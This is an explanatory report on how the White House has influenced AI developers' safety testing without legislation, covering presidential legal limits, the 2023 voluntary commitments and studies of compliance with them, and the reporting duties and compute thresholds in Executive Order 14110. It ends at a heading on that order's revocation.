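# How the White House sets AI safety norms without legislation

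## What a president can and cannot order an AI company to do

No US federal statute requires a company to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model for safety before releasing it, or to ask the government's permission to release it. Since 2023, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have still influenced how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI test, secure and release their models, through meetings, voluntary pledges, executive orders, testing agreements, government purchasing and export controls. Some of these tools have the force of law, while the others work only if companies decide they are better off agreeing than refusing.

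A president can direct federal agencies, but he can order private companies to act only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him that power. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress by an attorney at its research service, treats this as settled law. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to produce guidelines within 270 days to help developers look for flaws in their own models, but developers did not have to follow them. Biden had to rely on a statute for a separate part of the order, which required companies to report to the government. His instructions to agencies did not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, because the order excluded them from its definition of "agency".

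### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, by six votes to three according to Annenberg Classroom.

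Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had passed laws that allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it called one of the procedures "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Truman's lawyers also relied on his role as commander in chief, but Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities.

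Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its greatest, because he adds whatever Congress can delegate to the powers he already has. Anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
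2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority or where nobody is sure who holds it. Inaction by Congress may in practice invite him to act.
3. The act conflicts with the will of Congress. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress altogether.

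Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had neither authorised the seizure nor left the question open. Three existing statutes set out other ways to deal with such a crisis, and Truman had used none of them.

Cases in Richards's guide show how much an order's legality depends on what Congress has authorised or accepted. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry to the country because the immigration statute, in the Court's words, "exudes deference" to the president. In *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915) it accepted a presidential practice of setting aside public land without statutory authority, because Congress had let at least 252 earlier orders stand. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) an appeals court struck down an order that withheld federal grants from cities over their immigration policies, because Congress holds the power to spend and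 had not delegated it.

An order forbidding OpenAI to offer a new model to American customers would therefore need a statute behind it. Without one, the president's authority would at best fall in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Truman made a general appeal to national security when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him even though nearly every weapon required steel. The categories of presidential power are not sharply divided, though, and the Court later described them as points on a spectrum.

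Jackson thought a president's influence extended beyond his legal powers. He wrote of a gap between a president's "paper powers" and his "real powers", and said a president often "may win, as a political leader, what he cannot command under the Constitution". In a footnote he quoted a historian on the Tudor monarchs, who made some law by proclamation but used the power so tactfully that nobody forced a decision on its legal limits. Voluntary pledges by AI companies similarly leave the limits of a president's power untested, because a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. Judges can still step in where informal pressure becomes coercion.

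### The statutes a president can draw on

When White House action on AI legally binds companies, its authority usually comes from one of a few statutes, none of which is an AI safety law.

Under the main parts of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can make businesses accept government contracts and put them first when national defence requires it, can offer loans and purchases to expand production, and can set up voluntary agreements with industry (*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, Congressional Research Service, 2026). A president can also use the act to demand information from companies, as Biden did with AI developers in 2023. The act no longer allows a president to requisition property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense has noted.

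The Defense Production Act is a less stable foundation than it looks because it needs regular renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date for most of its provisions to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump was still invoking part of it, to finance oil production, on 22 October. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the power over contracts to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

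The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block or restrict certain transactions with a foreign element once he has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026). In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the act did not let Trump impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", but Chief Justice John Roberts replied that they "cannot bear such weight" and noted that no earlier president had read the act that way, as SCOTUSblog reported in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). A president who claimed a new power over AI models from a general phrase in an old statute could expect the same objection.

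The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with a foreign person inside the United States. This requirement can apply to what an AI company supplies to overseas customers or shares with its foreign staff, but it does not give the department a general power to approve domestic releases.

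Procurement law lets the government choose its suppliers and write conditions into their contracts. Related statutes let officials exclude a supplier by formally designating it a supply-chain risk, meaning that they judge it to endanger government systems. Purchasing gives the government strong but limited influence over companies. Richards cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court invalidated an order against contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

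The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. It does not require companies to test AI models, but a company that publicly promises to test its models and then does not may have deceived its customers.

### What each kind of document can do

The White House often releases an order on AI, a summary and a set of company pledges on the same day, but they differ a good deal in legal force.

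| Document | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Whether a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies; private firms only where a statute or the Constitution supplies the power | The president or a successor, by a new order; Congress, unless the power is the president's alone | Yes, usually in a suit against the officials who carry it out |
| Presidential memorandum | The same people as an executive order with the same content | The same people as for an executive order | On the same terms as an executive order |
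| Agency guidance | Officials, where the issuing body has authority over them; firms only if a regulation or contract adopts it | The agency that issued it | Sometimes, if it is final and has legal consequences |
| Voluntary commitment | No one by statute | The company | Not the pledge as such, but a court can hear a claim that a company deceived people by breaking it |
| Fact sheet | No one | The White House, at any time | No, because it has no legal effect |

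Richards reported that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considers an executive order and a presidential memorandum to have the same legal effect if their substance is the same. In practice, they differ in when they must be published. Orders must appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, unless they affect only agencies and officials or lack general legal effect. Memoranda appear there only when the president decides that they have general legal effect. A president can also use a memorandum to exercise powers granted by statute, as in the one Reuters described in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

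An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it in a day. George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992 about notices on union membership; Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush reinstated it, and Barack Obama revoked it again. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund it. It seldom cancels one outright, because a president who supports the order can veto the bill. One study that Richards cited found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. If Congress writes the terms of an order into a statute, a later president cannot revoke them alone.

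Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute most challengers use against federal agencies, courts can review what an agency does to carry out a president's order but not the president's own acts. Companies and cities therefore tend to sue the agency rather than the president.

An order that binds only officials may still change how companies behave. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Nine days later he posted that the White House considered anyone who kept the old term "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter told clients that the order imposed no duty or penalty on private parties, but still advised companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings to agencies.

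The law firm Arnold & Porter gave similar advice about voluntary commitments. It warned that regulators or private parties might sue over a broken pledge as a deceptive practice, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission might act if a public company's breach misled its investors. Customers might write the pledged standards into contracts, and courts might come to treat those standards as the measure of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. The firm cited no case in which a court had penalised an AI developer on such grounds.

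### The agencies that do the work

Since a president acts mostly through agencies, much depends on which one he picks.

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, advises the president and helps to draft AI policy.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, coordinates draft executive orders and instructs agencies on how to buy and use AI.
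- The Commerce Department has two relevant arms. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under agreements with developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps to protect the government's most sensitive computer systems.
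- The Treasury administers economic sanctions and works with banks on cybersecurity.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law against companies.

### Frontier models and pre-release testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet, which lets them change or withdraw it later, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back.

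The Biden administration's 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

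In pre-release testing, the government or other outsiders evaluate a model before the public can use it. The developer gives them access to a near-final version. The testers set it tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and try to get around its safeguards. This adversarial work is called red-teaming. The developer can then fix the flaws they find before anyone else exploits them.

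Early access also gives the government a chance to ask for more time. If developers start waiting for official approval even though no law requires it, the result is a de facto licensing system that Congress never enacted.

### Four questions

How close a White House initiative comes to such a system depends on what legal power backed it, what the companies did, who checked their compliance, and how it ended. A request backed by a usable statute is harder to refuse than one backed only by the president's displeasure. Signing a pledge costs a company little, but delaying a product or handing over a model for testing costs more. A developer can report on its own compliance, but an outside tester with access to the model may find what the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A successor may revoke an order, a court may block it, a deadline may pass without result, or the companies may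 keep up the practice after the pressure has gone.

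## The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Biden obtained the first major pledge of this kind on 21 July 2023, three years before six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and tell the public what the models could and could not do. No statute gave Biden the power to compel the seven companies to do any of this, but he could offer them a public ceremony and let them know that rules might follow. The White House announced the same day that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

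### From the May meeting to sixteen signatories

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for developing AI with safeguards. At the companies' request, the White House hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity. Its fact sheet of 21 July describes both meetings and lists 20 foreign governments that officials had consulted about the pledge, including Japan, Britain, Kenya and Brazil. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy of the fact sheet, titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

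Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined as a second group of signatories on 12 September 2023, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, as Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Some of the later signatories largely do not develop their own models, so promises to protect model weights meant little for them.

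The companies could legally have refused, and this shaped what they agreed to. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the companies accepted only the commitments they wanted, and that none seemed to cover training data.

### The eight commitments

The promises themselves are in a short document that went out with the fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They cover these subjects:

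1. Red-teaming. Companies would use both their own staff and independent experts. They would look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, for hacking ability, for dangers when a model controls other tools or physical systems, for the ability to copy itself, and for bias.
2. Information sharing. Companies would set up or join a forum for common safety standards, and work towards exchanging information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards.
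3. Security of model weights. Companies would restrict access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect threats from insiders.
4. Reports of flaws by outsiders. Companies would offer bounties or prizes to people who found weaknesses in their AI systems, or extend the schemes they already ran for ordinary software bugs.
5. Marking of AI-generated content. Companies would develop watermarks or provenance data, which record where a file came from, and tools for checking whether their own system had made it.
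6. Public reporting. Companies would publish a model's capabilities, its limitations, their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
7. Research on risks to society. Companies would support their trust and safety teams and work on AI safety, privacy and the protection of children.
8. Public benefit. Companies would support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

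### Where the text is narrower than the fact sheet

The fact sheet reads as a set of promises about the companies' AI systems in general. The table shows the fact sheet's wording, as copied by AGORA, beside that of the full White House text.

| Subject | Fact sheet | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing of AI systems "before their release" | Red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope" |
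| Information sharing | Sharing with industry, governments, civil society and academia | "Work toward" sharing among companies and governments; contact with civil society and academia "as appropriate" |
| Model weights | Release only "when intended and when security risks are considered" | Protection of unreleased weights for models in scope; no promise to consider risks before publishing weights |
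| Reports of flaws | A way for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems | Bounties, contests or prizes for systems in scope, or a place in an existing bounty scheme |
| AI-generated content | Mechanisms to ensure users know "when content is AI generated" | Audio and visual content only, from systems in scope launched after the watermark exists; default assistant voices exempt |
| Public reporting | Reports on AI systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Reports on significant new public releases in scope; dangerous capabilities only where disclosure is responsible |
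| Risks to society | Research, and "rolling out AI that mitigates" the dangers | Research, and a general commitment to work on managing the risks |
| Public benefit | Development and deployment of advanced AI for society's greatest challenges | The same aim in the heading; support for research, training and public education in the detail |

The most important words in the commitments are "in scope", because the White House limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models already at that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The limit appears in the five commitments with the most concrete duties, which cover red-teaming, model weights, reports of flaws, AI-generated content and public reporting, so none of those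 duties applied to the models that the public was already using.

Lawyers and policy analysts quickly noticed this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. The think tank CNAS (2023) compared the two wordings on 24 July. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the focus on frontier models a notable feature of the announcement. There is a case for this focus, since people know least about the dangers of models stronger than any yet released.

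The definition is hard to apply, though. The White House gave no measure of "overall" power, so a model that was much better than GPT-4 at hacking but no better at most other things could arguably fall outside the pledge. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the pledge covered more models every year as the industry overtook GPT-4. If it meant the date of each release, the pledge covered only models more powerful than any already released, and a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could keep releasing models without ever having to red-team them or report on them.

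For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than any the signing company had already produced. A new Cohere model would be covered if it was more powerful than Cohere's earlier ones, even if it was weaker than GPT-4. But the document also added qualifications. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law, other regulations and the company's contracts, and companies had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

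The full text goes further than the fact sheet in some respects. Only the full text mentions models that copy themselves, and only there did companies agree to publish their red-teaming procedures. It is oddly vague about timing, however. The preamble describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and the reporting commitment refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but the red-teaming commitment does not explicitly require testing to finish before release.

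Neither version has a deadline, an inspector or a penalty. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify whose regulations. A signatory could therefore argue that a state or European law had already released it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some developers report to the government but did not replace the commitments. Wang and colleagues noted that the order's later repeal did not cancel the commitments.

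### Whether the FTC could enforce a voluntary promise

The only legal basis for enforcing the commitments is the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could use it against a company that broke its commitments. The agency had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged companies' claims that they followed voluntary advertising codes.

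To show deception, the FTC needs a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The agency restated that standard in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. If a signatory released a powerful new model with no outside red-teaming, the FTC would have to meet that standard to show deception.

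The FTC would first have to show that the company had made a promise to consumers, which looks easy for several signatories. Senior figures from all seven original companies affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the full list, including the limit on scope. The broader wording of the fact sheet would be harder to hold against a company, because the White House wrote it.

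Then the agency would have to prove that the company had broken the promise. It would need evidence that the model was "overall more powerful" than the relevant comparison, that the launch was a "major" public release, and that no independent expert had taken part in the testing. Proving the lack of an independent expert would probably require internal records. Other commitments would be even harder to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that a company failed to "work toward" sharing information or to "prioritize" research.

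The company would probably answer that the small print excluded its model. Kelley Drye thought this defence weaker than it sounds, because the FTC judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer rather than by a close reading of its terms. A customer who heard a chief executive promise external testing might reasonably expect the next product to be tested that way.

Finally, the promise would have to be material, meaning likely to affect what a customer chose or did. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model might care a good deal about outside testing. It would be harder to show that someone paying for a chatbot relied on the company's arrangements for detecting insider threats.

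The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments, although the law firm Kelley Drye thought it probably would find ways to enforce them. Most of the FTC's comparable privacy cases ended in settlements, so fewer court rulings support this kind of enforcement than the number of cases suggests.

The FTC's recent conduct is mixed evidence of how it would treat a broken commitment. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the agency reopened and set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The agency decided, according to the firm, that the complaint did not support a violation of Section 5 and that the order would unduly burden AI innovation. However, that case concerned what Rytr's customers might do with its tool, not a promise that Rytr had broken.

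On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (orders to produce documents) of more than 50 pages each. It asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026). A deception case would need these kinds of records, but Curi did not connect the demands with the 2023 pledge. When the FTC confirmed the investigation two weeks earlier, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

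State attorneys general have almost the same power under their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and promoted it as suitable for young people (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). The courts have not yet ruled on those allegations. If the states win, it will be easier to argue that a company's general assurances about safety are claims that consumers rely on.

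### How well the companies kept their word

With no official inspector, the most thorough check has come from academics. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based directly on their wording, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

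The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
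| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight companies documented outside red-teaming; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented a channel for sharing non-public information with the government |
| Model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| Reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or visual models and passed automatically |
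| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Public benefit | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights by either of the two averages that Wang and colleagues give, 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The averages differ because they scored Palantir at zero in one place and at 100 per cent in another. This discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

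A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of compliance. A developer with excellent security might not disclose the details because they could help a thief. The researchers also scored each company on its flagship model, and some of those models may have fallen outside the commitments' scope.

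The method could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers did not accept every claim companies made. Meta considered that it had fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

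### Whether the pledge changed what companies did

There is some evidence that the pledge helped spread safety practices. After a year, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories to describe their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on information sharing and reporting.

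Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join such a body. The forum later published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

The commitments have a weaker link to published safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. Such frameworks were not part of the July 2023 commitments. They were central to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All seven of the White House's original signatories signed in Seoul, as did xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, and foreign companies such as Samsung and Mistral AI. The White House pledge may have provided a precedent, but the overlap in signatories does not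 show that it produced the frameworks.

Sceptics reply that the companies would have done much of this anyway. Kelley Drye observed that some of the commitments described practices already common among the signatories. The scores fit that explanation. The seven original companies averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but very few documented a programme to detect insider threats.

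Commercial interest does not explain everything, since a company that offers bounties for finding flaws has good reason to publicise those bounties, and half the signatories showed no sign of doing so. But Wang and colleagues could not separate the pledge's effect from what the companies would have done without it, because they did not score the companies' practices before July 2023 or those of developers outside the pledge, such as xAI. They recommended that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they had done about each commitment, partly to show whether the pledge had changed their behaviour.

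## The 2023 executive order that made developers report to the government, and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which he had promised in July. Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to share safety information with the government. In July, the companies had agreed to "work toward" sharing such information with governments. For about a year, developers of the largest models had a legal duty to tell the government what they were building. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

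### What developers had to report

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty under the act. The duty covered any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or that showed an intent to develop one. The Biden administration wanted three kinds of information from these companies, "on an ongoing basis":

1. Training plans. Companies had to report current and planned work on training such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
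2. Model weights. They had to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
3. Red-team results. They had to report how a finished model performed in adversarial tests, and what they had done to make it safer.

The red-team tests were meant to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, had not yet written. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help non-state groups seeking biological weapons.

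Because of the word "any", section 4.2 required a company to report the tests it had run but did not require it to run them. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have had no result to submit. The Commerce Department also gained no power to delay or forbid a release. Biden therefore made the July promise to share information compulsory but left the promise to red-team voluntary.

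Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they didn't train models on it. Officials could then compare a developer's stated plans with the hardware available to carry them out.

The section also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities. Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead of the Defense Production Act. The emergency statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and the White House's *House Document 118-75* records that Biden told Congress malicious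 hacking remained one.

### How the compute thresholds worked

The order defined a dual-use foundation model largely by the dangerous things it could do. A developer cannot know this for certain before training the model, so the Biden administration also set a temporary threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could replace these thresholds with its own technical conditions.

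Developers can estimate the compute of a planned model with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

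| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical general model | 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Larger hypothetical general model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Hypothetical protein model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes, under the biological threshold |

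A general model trained on 20 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 833 billion parameters. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 100 billion of them for each token would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the same data, well below the threshold.

The biological threshold was lower because models of proteins and DNA are usually much smaller than chatbots, yet could conceivably help someone design a pathogen. While the order was in force, this threshold probably covered at least one model, ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. Its largest version had 98 billion parameters and took just over 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the threshold.

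The reporting rule covered a computing cluster if its machines shared a data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, so they would take about a month. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would meet the threshold. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the chip is about twice as fast and 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which precision to use.

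A compute threshold is attractive because a company can calculate a model's training compute before spending the money, and because very few companies come near the threshold. But training compute is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and they can improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. Where to set the threshold is also a matter of judgement. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a level that all three general models in the table exceed.

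### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The reporting duty was based on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. The president may also use it to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department had long used the section to make manufacturers answer questionnaires about their capacity and suppliers.

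Supporters of the order read this power broadly. They argued that developers of frontier models are part of American industry, and that the government has to ask them for information to judge what that industry offers the military and how easily a foreign spy could steal from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has broadened the act's definition of national defence over the years, and with it the purposes for which a president may use the act. The definition now includes the protection of critical infrastructure, a purpose that the Biden administration named in section 4.2 of the order. The order also required only information from the companies.

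Critics replied that Congress wrote the act to get things produced, not to supervise products that companies were already making for ordinary customers. Biden was using neither of its main powers, over contracts and over productive capacity. The critics saw the power to collect information as an aid to those two, suited to studying an industry at a particular time. They objected to stretching it into permanent oversight of a commercial product's safety, which they said Congress could establish by law if it wanted to.

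Past uses of the act could support either side. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a memo for the Hudson Institute think tank, observed that the government had used the act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defence. Biden used it for clean energy technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some members of Congress objected. A court might infer from this history that Congress accepts a broad reading, since it has kept renewing the act, or it might equally decide that loose use in the past does not show what the act's words mean.

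The reporting duty was probably easier to justify for some information than for the rest. Officials could plausibly need to know about training capacity and the security of weights to judge whether the country could rely on its AI industry in a war. Tests of whether a model could copy itself look more like a product safety matter, although an army planning to use the model would also want the results. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs has made a broad reading of section 705 riskier, but that section at least expressly mentions reports, whereas the emergency statute in the tariff case did not mention tariffs.

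No court decided the question, because no developer sued. The companies had promised something similar three months before the order, and answering a confidential questionnaire was much easier than fighting the government in public. The Trump administration later threatened to use the same act against Anthropic for a different purpose.

### What companies reported, and the rule that never took effect

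The White House announced on 29 January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, including about their safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security later described its work that year as a pilot survey.

Little else about the answers is public. The act restricts the disclosure of information that companies submit in confidence, which protects trade secrets and details that could help a thief. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which developers replied, how complete their answers were, or whether officials acted on any of them. Section 4.2 gave officials no procedure for checking a company's red-team results by running their own tests. The AI Safety Institute's testing depended on separate agreements.

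On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule to replace the survey with regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Companies that had a large enough computing cluster, or planned to acquire one, would also have to notify the bureau. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to reply. The proposal raised the network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

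A quarterly schedule would have suited AI development better than a single survey, because a developer can plan, train and release a model within a year. It would also have strengthened the critics' objection, because a permanent rule looks less like an industry study. The public had until 11 October to comment, and the bureau did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

This delay mattered because a final regulation stays in force when a president revokes the order that prompted it. The department would have had to withdraw it formally and could have faced a lawsuit over its reasons for doing so. Since the rule was still only a proposal, it bound nobody, and the new administration could leave it unfinished.

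### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

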